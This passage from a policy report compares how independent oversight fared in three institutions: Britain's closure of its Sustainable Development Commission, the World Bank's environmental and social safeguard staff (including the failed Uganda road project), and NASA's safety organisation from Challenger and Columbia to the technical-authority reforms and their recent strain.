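This arrangement was more definite than any UNDP made when it dropped gender as a separate area. Someone was responsible for most functions, and a minister at the centre of government would question departments four times a year.

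The MPs in the last row sit on the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee, a cross-party body that examines the government's environmental record. It had opened an inquiry when Spelman announced the closure, and it reported in January 2011, before the plan came out. According to UK Parliament's summary, *Embedding sustainable development across Government* (2011), the Committee warned that losing the Commission's experience and resources put the government's green agenda at risk. It also thought Defra was the wrong department to lead. Its chair, Joan Walley, said, "Defra has the expertise, but it does not have the influence". The Committee wanted a new minister in the Cabinet Office to test decisions across government, and it wanted the Treasury to consider financial penalties for departments that did badly.

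Defra's spokesman answered with a plan he called a "triple-lock" (Russell, 2011, *Greener government could be derailed by quango cuts, say MPs*). Defra would test new policies, Defra and the Cabinet Office would review business plans, and the Committee would audit everyone's progress. In the first two, the government would be checking itself. The plan gave the Cabinet Office a share of the work, as the Committee had asked, but kept Defra in the lead and included no financial penalties.

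### Greener offices, uneven policy

The government's best results came from its own buildings. Defra's *Government Progress in Mainstreaming Sustainable Development* (2013) reports that between 2009–10 and 2011–12 departments cut greenhouse gas emissions by 12 percent, waste by 5 percent and water use by 3 percent, saving nearly £50 million. Eight of 21 departments had already met the 2015 target of a 25 percent cut in emissions. Under the previous targets, departments had taken nine years to cut emissions by 10 percent.

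The comparison is rough because the two sets of targets differ in scope and the Commission was still at work for the first of the two years. Even so, closing the Commission clearly did not stop progress on operations. Operational work is well suited to distribution, because a building manager can read a meter and the finance department welcomes lower bills. It also had the backing of the prime minister, who had personally promised a 10 percent cut in emissions within a year. Walley acknowledged that the prime minister's influence was clear.

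Policy was harder. Defra paid the consultancy Eftec to examine 125 impact assessments, which set out the costs and benefits of government proposals. Eftec found that just over half dealt with sustainable development well. About a quarter identified all the impacts but needed more rigour, and another quarter missed some that might be important. None ignored the subject. Canada's aid agency had done far worse with its compulsory gender analysis. But Eftec picked the assessments most relevant to sustainable development and had no comparable sample from the Commission's time, so its study cannot show whether appraisal improved or declined after the closure.

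Departments also had to include sustainable development commitments in their business plans and report on them each year. Many of the first reports, for 2011–12, contained little about policy, so Defra revised the guidance. The gap between plans and reports resembles the policy evaporation in aid agencies, though one year of thin reports is not enough to show that the same thing happened here. According to the National Audit Office (2013), however, the Committee regarded the Cabinet Office's reviews of business plans and the improved guidance on appraisal as key building blocks.

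### Fewer experts and unclear owners

The capacity the government lost is better documented than the capacity that replaced it. The TUC counted 55 redundancies at the Commission. Spelman had promised a stronger team at Defra. But according to FarmingUK's *Government must lead by example in run up to Rio+20*, CIWEM, a professional body for water and environmental managers, concluded that Defra lacked the resources for the job and that ministers were not really committed to it.

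Expertise survived in some departments. By 2013 at least six, including defence, education and health, had their own sustainable development units. The aid ministry went further than most by requiring an accredited adviser to assess each programme's effects on climate and the environment before it could be approved. The ministry responsible for welfare benefits relied more on volunteers. It had recruited about 900, who did everything from putting up posters to negotiating with the managers of their buildings. But the government no longer had a team of experts who worked with every department and could tell one of them that another had already solved its problem.

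Accountability was mixed. The Treasury introduced a requirement that departments report on sustainability in their annual accounts. The National Audit Office's *Sustainability reporting in central government* (2015) notes that the auditors had called this a significant step. In 2012 they found good compliance with many of the rules, but not all. The Committee still thought in 2013 that Defra and the Treasury needed to take ownership of this reporting, two years after a plan meant to settle who was responsible for what.

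The National Audit Office's *Environmental metrics* repeated the complaint about the government's later 25-year plan for the environment, finding that no single body was clearly responsible for performance across government. Holder's *Environmental Audit Committee* reports that the MPs also accused the government of having "no strategy or vision" for meeting the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. This doesn't prove that the Commission would have prevented these problems, since it had itself complained about weak leadership and been unable to fix it.

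### Scrutiny left to MPs

The government said the Environmental Audit Committee would take over the Commission's scrutiny role. The Committee was more independent in one respect, because no minister could cut off its funds. But it had already been scrutinizing the government's environmental record while the Commission existed, so the change reduced the number of outside scrutineers from two to one.

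The Committee also lacked the staff. In Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2011), a record of Commons questions two weeks before the closure, the Labour MP Alan Whitehead called the idea "a complete fantasy" unless the Committee's resources and organization changed. Spelman replied that the Committee would hold ministers to account, as select committees regularly do, and that she had written to ask whether some of the National Audit Office's 700 auditors might help. Two of the Commission's staff moved to the Committee on temporary secondment.

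The auditors gave the Committee some help by writing briefings on impact assessments, sustainability reporting and purchasing, and the Committee held several inquiries. But until March 2013 it had questioned only Defra and the Cabinet Office about mainstreaming, although the policy was meant to make every department responsible. It then announced that it would start calling the others.

The Commission had a staff of specialists who worked with officials while they drafted their plans and then assessed the results. The MPs on the Committee mostly question ministers about decisions already made, and ministers may decline to come. UK Parliament's *PM and Deputy need to show greater commitment on sustainability* (2013), which summarizes the Committee's follow-up report and another on the UN's Rio+20 summit, records that the deputy prime minister refused to answer the Committee's questions about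 his role at the summit.

The follow-up report also found that nobody was searching departments' plans for missing policies. The Committee wanted someone to do this, instead of only checking the policies that the government had put forward. A reviewer who sees only what departments submit is unlikely to notice what they have left out. The task would have suited the Commission, whose report on economic growth was not a response to any department's proposal.

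Walley concluded in 2013 that "the Government's commitment to sustainability is getting weaker", a month after Defra had reported "good progress". They were partly judging different things. Defra's firmest evidence concerned buildings and procedures, while the Committee was more worried about policy and political will. The Committee was also hardly neutral, because the arrangement it was judging had given it extra work without a proper staff. But no specialist body outside both government and Parliament remained to examine the two claims. There was also no good baseline, because nobody had assessed how far the 2005 strategy had changed policy.

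The Commission's independence had been fragile, because Spelman could close the Commission by withdrawing Defra's money, without new legislation. Brown, writing for the trade publication edie, quotes Carol Hatton, a lawyer at the conservation charity WWF-UK, who was "appalled at the speed and ease" of the closure. Hatton thought a stronger Cabinet Office could not replace the Commission, because only an institution outside government could give independent advice and scrutiny.

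### The Office for Environmental Protection

Leaving the European Union led the British government to create another outside watchdog. While Britain was a member, the European Commission could take it to court for breaking environmental law. Parliament partly replaced this oversight through the Environment Act of 2021, which set up the Office for Environmental Protection for England and Northern Ireland.

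The Environmental Audit Committee's chair told a UK Parliament hearing that the planned Office for Environmental Protection needed a status parallel to the National Audit Office's to avoid the fate of the Sustainable Development Commission. Witnesses discussed giving it a protected budget line or a separate budget voted on by Parliament. The government rejected the Committee's advice to make the Office answer directly to Parliament, according to a later UK Parliament hearing with its first chair, Glenys Stacey. Auditors had raised a related concern about the draft law, under which Defra would fund the watchdog and appoint its chair, according to Climate Home News' *MPs call to expand post-Brexit green programme across whole government*.

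The Office is nevertheless harder to remove than the Commission was, because abolishing it would take an act of Parliament. It also has stronger powers. It reports every year on the government's environmental plan, investigates public authorities that may have broken environmental law, and can take them to court but cannot fine them. In December 2024 it found that Defra, its own sponsor, had failed to comply with the law on sewage overflows, as had the Environment Agency and the water regulator Ofwat. In May 2025 it advised publicly that the government's planning bill would weaken environmental protection, and ministers amended the bill that summer.

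These powers restore outside scrutiny of environmental law and targets, and in some ways improve on it, but they do not restore the Commission's wider role. The Office does not help the education or defence ministry write better policy, and its remit excludes the social and economic parts of sustainable development. Scrutiny of departments' purchasing and office management still falls largely to MPs and the National Audit Office.

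Defra has too little capacity to act on criticism. According to CIEEM, the professional body for ecologists, the National Audit Office found in January 2026 that Defra lacked the money, expertise and computer systems to regulate properly. The Public Accounts Committee, which oversees public spending, has since reached a similar conclusion and noted shortages of key skills at Natural England, the government's conservation agency.

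## Environmental and social safeguard staff at the World Bank

The World Bank lends to governments for roads, dams and schools. Unlike Britain, which closed its Commission, the Bank kept environmental and social specialists to check its projects, and it gave the most senior ones a separate reporting line. But the specialists who followed a project from month to month depended heavily on its managers for work and money.

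The safeguard policies are rules that the Bank has written since the 1980s to keep its projects from harming people and the environment. Before the Bank approves a loan, the borrower must assess the project's risks and plan how to limit them. The Bank must then check that the borrower carries out the plan.

In 1992 an inquiry, the Morse Commission, reported that the Bank had failed to enforce its policies at the Sardar Sarovar Dam in India. The Bank then created the Inspection Panel, which investigates complaints from affected people and reports to the board instead of to management. In 1999 the Bank added an internal compliance unit to oversee safeguard work.

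### Who assigns, pays and signs

The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group described how projects found environmental and social specialists in *Safeguards and Sustainability Policies in a Changing World* (2010). Each project has a task team leader, who usually works in a department for one sector, such as transport. In practice, leaders found specialists through a kind of internal market. Leaders complained that specialists were unavailable when needed, and specialists complained that they could not predict demand for their time. The regions had environmental and social units, so the leader was not necessarily the specialist's boss. But a specialist who needs invitations to join teams has a reason to avoid a reputation for causing trouble. The evaluators reported that this market served projects badly, but they did not report that leaders shunned strict specialists.

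Management set money aside for safeguard work while a team prepared a loan, but not for supervision, the years of checking that follow approval. During supervision, a team leader short of money might have to choose between a site visit by a social specialist and another week of an engineer's time. (NASA's safety staff were in a similar position, since the programmes they checked paid for much of their work.) One country director pointed out that the Bank paid its financial and procurement specialists "off the top", before dividing money among projects, and wanted the same for safeguards.

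Who signed off on a project's safeguards depended on its risk category. Category A covered projects likely to do serious harm, B those with more limited effects, and C those with little or none. A regional safeguards advisor oversaw every category A project and any others that looked especially risky. For the rest, the Bank delegated safeguard work to the department managing the project, so the same managers promoted the loan and answered for its safeguards.

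In 2006 the Bank merged its environmental and social network with its infrastructure network, much as Google in 2024 moved responsible-AI researchers into the division that builds its models. To avoid a conflict of interest, it moved the regional advisors and the compliance unit from the merged network to its operations services group. This protected the staff who cleared the riskiest loans, but the specialists on ordinary projects stayed under the same vice-president as the departments they served.

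A manager under pressure to lend has a reason to save time and money at every step. A junior specialist costs less than a senior one, and money saved on supervision can pay for something else. Classifying a project as category B is also quicker than classifying it as category A, which requires a fuller assessment and often an outside signature. Career incentives also discouraged safeguard work. A country director said, "Nobody wants to work on safeguards," and one manager told the evaluators that promotions favoured staff who ran their own projects over those who provided safeguard services.

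### The 2010 evaluation

The evaluators drew a random sample of 252 projects that the Bank approved in fiscal years 1999 to 2008, about 18 percent of those with safeguard risks. They read the project files, visited selected projects, surveyed staff and outside organizations, and interviewed managers and clients. These methods give their findings a firmer basis than most of the gender evaluations had.

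They concluded that the policies had helped to prevent or limit large-scale harm. Preparation was satisfactory in 85 percent of the projects, but more than a third had inadequate supervision. Management had set no money aside for supervision, though this was probably not the only cause, because the policies also gave much more detailed instructions for preparation. The Bank's managers noticed the same drop. Seventy-six percent were satisfied with environmental safeguards during preparation and 52 percent during supervision. For social safeguards, 65 percent were satisfied during preparation and 41 percent during supervision.

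Supervision was adequate in about four-fifths of category A projects. In category B, which the Bank mostly left to the sector departments, it was inadequate in between a third and a half of projects. Category A projects also received more money and attention, so the gap can't be attributed to independence alone. The evaluators still blamed delegation for part of it, and warned that the Bank's next scandals could come from projects it had classed as low-risk.

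Records were also poor. Half of the completion reports for category B projects contained no information on how the safeguards had performed, and the evaluators could confirm in only two-thirds of the sample that projects had limited the harm they caused.

They recommended giving the regional environmental and social units the responsibility and the budget for safeguard oversight. Management refused, saying that regions differed and that the recommendation "will need to be dropped from further monitoring". It promised its own review of staffing and budgets instead. A member of the board's committee asked why safeguards should differ from procurement, which procurement managers controlled.

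The model for the recommendation was the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. The IFC had a central environmental and social department, with 50 specialists in 2009, but this evidently did not guarantee protection from commercial pressure. IFC staff described pressure from investment departments to choose category B over A to speed things up, and more than a quarter of IFC projects had inadequate supervision. The evaluators judged that the Bank would have put 10 of the 37 category B projects in their IFC sample in category A.

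### The operational managers' reply

Operational managers reply that reviewers in other departments delay projects without improving them. They argue that these reviewers get no credit when a road opens on time but may be blamed if something goes wrong, and so ask for more studies than the project needs.

The evaluation partly supports them. Of the 252 projects, 15 were in too high a risk class and only one was in too low a class. Those 15 required extra preparation by the Bank and the borrower. Many team leaders thought that fear influenced these decisions more than evidence did. Three outside experts who advised the evaluators called the Bank's compliance culture "detrimental to the achievement of key development objectives" and thought that getting projects signed off took effort away from supervision.

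But this argument works better against reviewing paperwork from a distance than against independence. A specialist who visits a construction site every month can be useful to the project without depending on its manager for her budget. Putting one project in too low a class can do more damage than putting 15 in too high a class, as the Bank soon learned in Uganda.

### The road from Kamwenge to Fort Portal

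In 2011 the Bank approved an additional $75 million for its Uganda Transport Sector Development Project to upgrade 66 kilometres of road in the west of the country. Management later investigated its own conduct and published the results in the World Bank's *Uganda Transport Sector Development Project* (2016), which is unusually frank for an organization's account of itself. Two experts with no previous connection to the project, a Bank director and a retired division chief, carried out the main review. They interviewed about 30 people but did not speak to the government or the communities.

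The Bank was in a hurry because it had about $70 million available for the project and had to use it within the fiscal year, according to the minutes of a meeting in October 2010. Most of the discussion at the meeting concerned procurement and corruption. The updated environmental and social assessment proposed category A, but the Bank later changed this to B, and there is no explanation in the minutes or the project's safeguard data sheet. The reviewers thought the Bank had probably followed its habit of giving additional loans the same category as the original project. As a result, the road did not get the extra money and scrutiny that category A would have brought.

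According to management, the regional safeguards advisors were responsible for classifying projects, and they already had a separate reporting line. Their independence did not prevent the mistake. An independent reviewer can still follow a bad precedent, particularly when everyone involved sees the project as a standard road.

The assessment warned of what would later happen. It said that without a strict rule against fraternizing, workers' camps could become "hotspots for prostitution or illicit sexual relationships". Sexual abuse of minors was already common in Uganda, and the project would bring some 400 workers into poor villages. But the assessment mentioned the danger only briefly, and the construction contract included no adequate measures against it. The warning weakened from one document to the next, much as gender commitments did in the aid agencies.

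The preparation budget was $50,000, less than a tenth of one percent of the loan. The Bank sent supervision missions about twice a year, and until April 2015 they included only one social specialist, who was junior. Management had chosen staff who knew about resettlement because the road was expected to displace 2,200 people, a figure that later rose to more than 2,800. Nobody on the team had the skills to find out whether workers were abusing children. The reviewers found no record that the team or its managers had asked for more resources.

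The contractor arrived in August 2013 and began work without an approved plan for managing environmental and social risks. The Bank's team asked for this plan on at least three missions between June 2014 and May 2015. By June 2014 the team knew that construction had begun before everyone had received compensation, and that people still lived inside the blasting safety zone. The Bank lowered the project's safeguard rating to "highly unsatisfactory", the bottom of a six-point scale, and work stopped for a time. In November it raised the rating by two steps, although serious problems remained. The reviewers judged that the team had followed up repeatedly, but that the Bank had failed to use its power to withhold money for long enough to force a change.

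### The complaint

On December 17, 2014, residents brought the Bank's Kampala office a complaint intended for the Inspection Panel. It alleged that road workers were having sexual relations with underage girls, among other abuses. Bank staff opened the letter and shared it with the Uganda National Roads Authority, the agency responsible for the road, exposing the complainants to possible retaliation. The Bank later set up a telephone line for reporting reprisals and received no reports.

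Management sent two fact-finding missions in January and February 2015, staffed mostly by people who had been supervising the project. They found nothing to support the claims of child abuse. A local charity, Joy for Children Uganda, had been investigating the same allegations, but some Bank staff distrusted it because it was also campaigning over the Bank's safeguard rules. In May the charity announced it would publish its findings. A joint visit by the charity, the Bank and the roads authority then confirmed two cases of child sexual abuse, five months after the complaint.

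The missions had little independence, because any harm they found would reflect on their own supervision. They also lacked staff with the experience to ask about abuse, so changing the reporting line alone might not have led them to find it. Managers were also stretched. One person managed the Bank's transport work for all of Africa, a job now divided among three people, and the Uganda office had only an acting head from January to May.

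In August 2015 a Bank mission reported that community leaders had seen the workers' behaviour improve significantly. Three weeks later the residents complained to the Panel again. According to the Bank Information Center's *Uganda Transport Sector Development Project*, the Bank suspended financing on October 22. In December it cancelled the project, and the World Bank (2015) admitted to inadequate supervision and a "lack of follow-through after serious issues were identified".

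The Panel delivered its investigation report in August 2016. It found several breaches of the Bank's policies that had contributed to harm in the communities, some of it extremely grave. Management acknowledged serious weaknesses at every stage. It said it had not consulted the communities enough, had failed to foresee the full range of social effects, and had assigned staff without the necessary skills and experience. The case shows the value of a body that outsiders can reach without going through a project's managers. But the Panel acts on complaints, and construction had been under way for more than a year when this one arrived.

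Rushing the loan also gained very little. The contractor arrived 26 months after the board approved the loan, mainly because procurement was slow. A proper social assessment could have fitted into that time without delaying the road, so the managers' complaint about slow reviewers does not apply in this case.

### New reporting lines and new rules

By 2016 the Bank had grouped its specialists by subject, with social and environmental staff in their own departments. The regional advisors were still in a separate unit for operations policy. Their formal role ended when the board approved a loan, so they had no part in supervision, the stage at which the Uganda project went most visibly wrong.

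Management's plan extended the advisors' role to the whole life of high-risk projects. They would monitor these projects regularly and send assessments and recommendations to the directors responsible. A committee under the Bank's chief officer for environmental and social standards would discuss the most difficult cases every month. The Bank also hired eight more social specialists and began recruiting another eight. These changes improved capacity and gave the advisors a stronger voice, but the directors still decided what to do.

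A review of safeguards in 38 of the Bank's projects in Uganda found that internal reports focused more on procurement and spending than on social and environmental problems. The review recommended changing the Bank's software so that safeguard specialists entered the safeguard ratings themselves, as financial and procurement staff already did for their own ratings. A project leader who disagreed with a bad rating would then have to argue with a named specialist.

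The Environmental and Social Framework, which the Bank has applied to new projects since October 2018, replaced most of the old policies with ten standards. They cover working conditions and community safety, which the old social policies had largely left out, and require projects to have a way of handling complaints. The framework also replaced the old risk categories with four risk levels, which should make it harder to class a dangerous road with a harmless one. The standards would have made the danger in Uganda harder to overlook, but someone with enough time and seniority would still have had to act on it.

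Predictions about the reforms, made before the new framework took effect, were mixed. The Bretton Woods Project's *How will the World Bank reform after its disastrous Uganda transport project?* (2017) reported concerns that the Bank would not learn from the project. The Accountability Research Center (2018) thought the changes might prevent similar harm elsewhere, but also observed that management generally responds defensively to Panel cases.

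A later case in Tanzania is discouraging. In 2024 the Bank suspended payments to a tourism project around Ruaha National Park after allegations that rangers had killed and evicted local people. The Inspection Panel again found failures in the Bank's supervision. The Bank had approved the project in 2017, after promising the Uganda reforms but under the old safeguard policies, so the case is evidence about its supervision more than about the new standards.

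## NASA's safety organization from Challenger to Columbia and after

NASA kept its safety staff but cut their numbers, and much of their work came to depend on the programmes they checked, just as supervision at the World Bank depended on project managers' budgets. Fourteen astronauts died in the space shuttle accidents of 1986 and 2003, and the investigators of both blamed a safety organization with too few people and too little independence.

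### Challenger and the "silent safety program"

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, when rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets and hot gas escaped. The evening before, in a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching in the cold. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to that call, and that there was none on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realized that no witness had mentioned the safety staff.

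At headquarters, NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety and had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25 percent of their time on shuttle safety and reliability, and another spent 10 percent. The Rogers Commission's chapter on safety reports that Marshall's safety workforce shrank as the number of flights grew, but it gives no total for the staff cuts. NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, and managers apparently thought that routine flights needed less checking. NASA had also had a crew safety panel, which met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. When its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged the panel into another group that did not take over its work.

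The remaining specialists mostly worked for the people they were supposed to check. Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. At the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, most safety offices reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttles for flight.

These weaknesses help to explain how NASA missed a clear pattern. The main booster joints had one O-ring problem in the first nine shuttle flights. From the tenth flight to the 25th, Challenger's last, more than half of the flights had one. Nobody analysed the trend, although Marshall's quality director said afterwards that, when properly assembled, "the data just jumps off the page". Anyone with the time and the assignment could have plotted the data, even without special independence.

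The safety staff were partly responsible for the poor flow of information. Until 1983, Marshall had to report flight-safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Johnson's safety director proposed the change that removed most of this requirement, and later said he had wanted to streamline the system. In 1985 Marshall found O-ring damage serious enough to place a formal constraint on the next six launches, but it did not tell the managers above it.

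Later accounts provide less independent support for the Commission's explanation than their number suggests. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, observes that journalists and academics have relied on the Commission's evidence and mainly added analysis to confirm it.

### The office NASA set up in 1986

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's Administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. In July 1986 the Administrator, James Fletcher, created a headquarters office that resembled the one recommended. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the office's head never received that direct authority, and safety work across NASA still depended on the programmes and centres for money.

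In 1990, the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, found that safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. It concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization" and recommended central funding, which NASA did not introduce.

In 1996 NASA handed most shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. NASA's staff moved from inspecting the work ("oversight") to reviewing the contractor's data ("insight"). The agency dropped tens of thousands of mandatory inspections and lost many experienced engineers. That November the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress had set up after the fatal Apollo 1 fire, found that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks.

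In 1999, after several close calls, a review team reported that the shuttle programme was treating past success as a reason to accept more risk, and that the safety organization was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch, so that it could block a launch. NASA had not made any such change by the time of Columbia's last mission.

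### Who bought safety

A piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during its launch on January 16, 2003, and hit the left wing. The shuttle disintegrated as it returned to Earth on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board studied the causes for seven months and concluded that NASA's culture and structure had contributed as much as the foam.

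NASA's safety policy was a form of mainstreaming. Headquarters set the rules, and programme and project managers were responsible for carrying them out and decided how to organize the work. Programmes bought safety services from a centre's safety office as their budgets allowed. The manager of the whole shuttle programme had a safety staff of one. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that in this system "programs sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them".

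One official at Johnson held four roles, representing the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety. Before each launch he organized a safety review on behalf of headquarters, so he was responsible for independently assessing his own work. Kennedy had moved its safety staff into the department that prepared the shuttles, although the Rogers Commission had criticized much the same arrangement 17 years earlier.

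The Board thought that safety practices were effective on the "shop floor" but weaker for the shuttle as a whole, just as British departments did better with their buildings than with their policies. No office or person in the programme's management had to combine the risks of the separate parts into one assessment. In 2001 the programme also stopped requiring this of Boeing, which analysed hazards for it.

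NASA's early briefings to the Board gave a very different picture, describing a cautious agency in which any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". This looks like decoupling, although many of the presenters may have believed what they said.

### How foam became a maintenance problem

Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and each safe landing made the next strike seem less important. Engineers and managers came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights, without enough analysis to justify this. In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off the tank and struck a booster. The review before the next flight repeated earlier arguments that foam was not dangerous, and the review before Columbia's flight did not discuss the incident. During Columbia's mission, the head of its management team looked up that reasoning and called it "lousy" in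 an email.

NASA's records made the pattern harder to see. The problem database included only foam strikes that someone had formally declared an anomaly. Another list tracked 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had granted waivers allowing 3,233 of them to fly without a redesign, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

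The Board's account of the foam differs from policy evaporation at the aid agencies, where staff forgot a commitment or never learned of it. NASA's engineers knew that the tank was not supposed to shed foam. They kept the requirement and the paperwork but changed what counted as a violation, and the programme that made this decision also needed to launch.

### The requests for images

The day after launch, film showed the foam had struck Columbia in a way NASA had never seen before. A group of engineers, the Debris Assessment Team, wanted images of the shuttle in orbit to see whether the wing had a hole. Shuttle programme managers refused. They assumed the damage was minor. They also assumed, without studying the question, that nothing could be done if the damage was serious.

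The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have shown it. The Board said this inverted the burden of proof, since an organization doing something so risky should require proof of safety instead. The team relied on a computer model called Crater, but the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for, and the Boeing engineers who ran it were new to the job. NASA had warned in October 2002 that moving this work from California to Houston would increase risk because few of the experienced engineers were willing to relocate.

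The team's findings lost force as they went up the hierarchy. The team briefed the engineers supporting the mission for 40 minutes, but the managers in charge heard a three-minute version. Engineers described their worries in emails that did not reach those managers. Some engineers worked after hours to simulate landings with a burst tyre, which suggests they expected little support for doing so openly.

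Safety staff were absent from the decision to launch Challenger. During Columbia's flight they were on the debris team, in the engineering support room and on the management team, but were largely silent in all three. Attending was not enough because they lacked their own funding and the means to do their own analysis. Anyone who objected would have faced people who almost always had more information.

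### Technical authority and the Navy

The Board recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, quotes Board member Stephen Turcotte's reason: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

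Under this arrangement, the shuttle programme could not on its own have reclassified foam strikes as a maintenance issue. A manager who wanted to fly with a known problem would have needed approval from engineers whose budget did not depend on the launch. The Board separately recommended that headquarters' safety office have its own funding and direct authority over all shuttle safety staff.

The model came largely from the US Navy. In 1963 the submarine Thresher sank, and two months later the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies submarines against flooding. A manager building a submarine can relax a SUBSAFE requirement only if the engineers responsible for it and a separate organization that checks compliance both agree. By 2003, Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves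 for at least eight years, long enough to outlast most budget disputes. Its leaders ask for dissent, and when nobody disagrees, they consider it management's job to look for objections.

Naval Reactors solved the problem without creating a larger safety department. The engineers who set the technical requirements are also responsible for safety, so the work is part of ordinary engineering, as advocates of mainstreaming would want. But the Navy keeps authority over requirements and money separate from managers with a delivery date.

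The comparison is limited because the Board chose organizations with good records and did not look for independent authorities that had failed. The Navy also had steadier budgets and far more operating experience with reactors than NASA had with the shuttle. A third example, the Aerospace Corporation, checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches with its involvement failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the rockets they used.

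### Culture, schedule and the organization chart

Someone could accept all these findings and still doubt that reorganizing would solve the problem. NASA was under pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station on time, and its managers had lost their curiosity about foam. A manager who sees no reason to request images can ignore an independent engineer as easily as any other. The Board called culture "a powerful force that can persist through reorganizations", and NASA had already reorganized its safety work in 1986 without lasting success.

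The Board considered this objection and weighed three options: better policies and procedures, grounding the shuttle, or changing the structure that controlled it. It thought better procedures might improve the culture, but only to a limited extent, and it rejected grounding because it did not want to end human spaceflight. It chose structural change because the structure was helping to produce the culture. When a programme pays the people who check its work, cost and schedule can influence their judgement without anyone intending it. The Board also expected people to become less vigilant as time passed, so it wanted safeguards that did not depend on vigilance.

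This answer is persuasive but incomplete. The 1986 reform is weak evidence against independence, because NASA created the office without the authority and funding that were supposed to make it independent. But independence alone would not have been enough in 2003, because an authority with the right to stop a launch would still have needed engineers who knew that Crater did not apply to such a large piece of foam. The Board also warned that more layers of protection can make an organization so complex that new kinds of failure appear.

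### How NASA built the authority, then rebuilt it

In 2004 NASA's Administrator, Sean O'Keefe, chose the retired rear admiral Walter Cantrell to set up the technical authority, according to SpaceNews. Cantrell had briefed the Columbia Board on SUBSAFE. NASA appointed "warrant holders", engineers who each held technical authority for one system, such as the orbiter, or one engineering discipline. Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005) reports that by April 2005 the technical authority had independent funding, and the chief safety officer had his own budget and direct authority over the shuttle's safety organization.

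Michael Griffin became Administrator that month and soon promised to improve the arrangement. According to notes of his remarks published by SpaceRef, he also said NASA would not "salute and say yes sir" to outside panels. The later design dropped the separate network of warrant holders and ran the authority from the chief engineer through the engineering department at each centre. This is in effect a hub-and-spoke structure with an independent reporting line. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the engineer who holds the authority on a project is funded separately from the project, and the centre's engineering managers sign her performance appraisal.

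Griffin probably made the change because he wanted the ordinary chain of command to make decisions. In a column that NASA (2013) has put online, he describes two lines of authority, one for programmes and one for the institutions that employ the engineers, and says disagreements between them can be appealed to a higher level. Warrant holders did not fit this scheme well because they were outside both lines.

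The redesign was also a compromise, because the Board had wanted to keep technical and programme authority entirely separate. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* shows that some people could hold both. They could not waive a requirement without the agreement of a technical authority who did not also hold programme authority. The rule for safety staff was stricter, and a project's lead safety engineer did not hold technical authority if the project funded her position.

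The arrangement faced a serious test in 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. The programme decided to launch, but the engineering and safety side appealed because foam could still come off part of the tank. The appeal reached Griffin, who let the launch go ahead, and the crew returned safely. He considered this proof that the system worked. The objection did reach the top without being weakened, unlike the engineers' worries about Columbia. But the objectors could not stop the launch, and the person who overruled them was also responsible for the schedule.

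The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence for the reform. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 more safely without changing anything. Under the old arrangement, the shuttle had flown safely 87 times in a row between the two accidents.

### Oversight since 2025

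At a staff meeting in June 2025, NASA executives said they wanted to make technical authority more "efficient", and one asked how much the agency should be spending on oversight. CNN's *In Scathing Letter, NASA Workers Rebuke ‘Rapid and Wasteful Changes’ at Agency* (2025) reports that 287 scientists and current and former employees signed a protest, 156 of them anonymously. The protest, Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration*, objects to any change in technical authority made for reasons other than safety and mission success. One signatory, the former astronaut Garrett Reisman, thought some change might be welcome because NASA had perhaps become too cautious after Columbia. He signed because he had little confidence that the administration would make the changes properly.

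The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's report for 2025, published in February 2026, gives four principles for technical authority: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programmes, adequate resources, and lasting support from leaders (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, 2026). The panel was particularly worried about resources and, according to SpaceQ, expected NASA's workforce to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960. Losing engineers can weaken a technical authority even if its formal position stays the same.

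The panel's main example was the 2024 crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner, which lost five thrusters and, for a time, some of its control near the space station. NASA did not declare a mishap, and staff at NASA and Boeing were unsure who made the decisions and who was responsible for the risk. The panel called this "a diffusion of safety accountability". It partly blamed the contract, because buying an unproven spacecraft much like a finished service had made it harder for NASA's engineers to insist on their own responsibility for the crew.

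NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, accepted much of the criticism. In NASA's announcement of the report, he said the agency had since classified the flight as a Type A mishap and was converting some contractor jobs to civil service posts to restore its own expertise. He also changed Artemis III, which the panel considered unsafe as planned, from a Moon landing to a test flight in Earth orbit.

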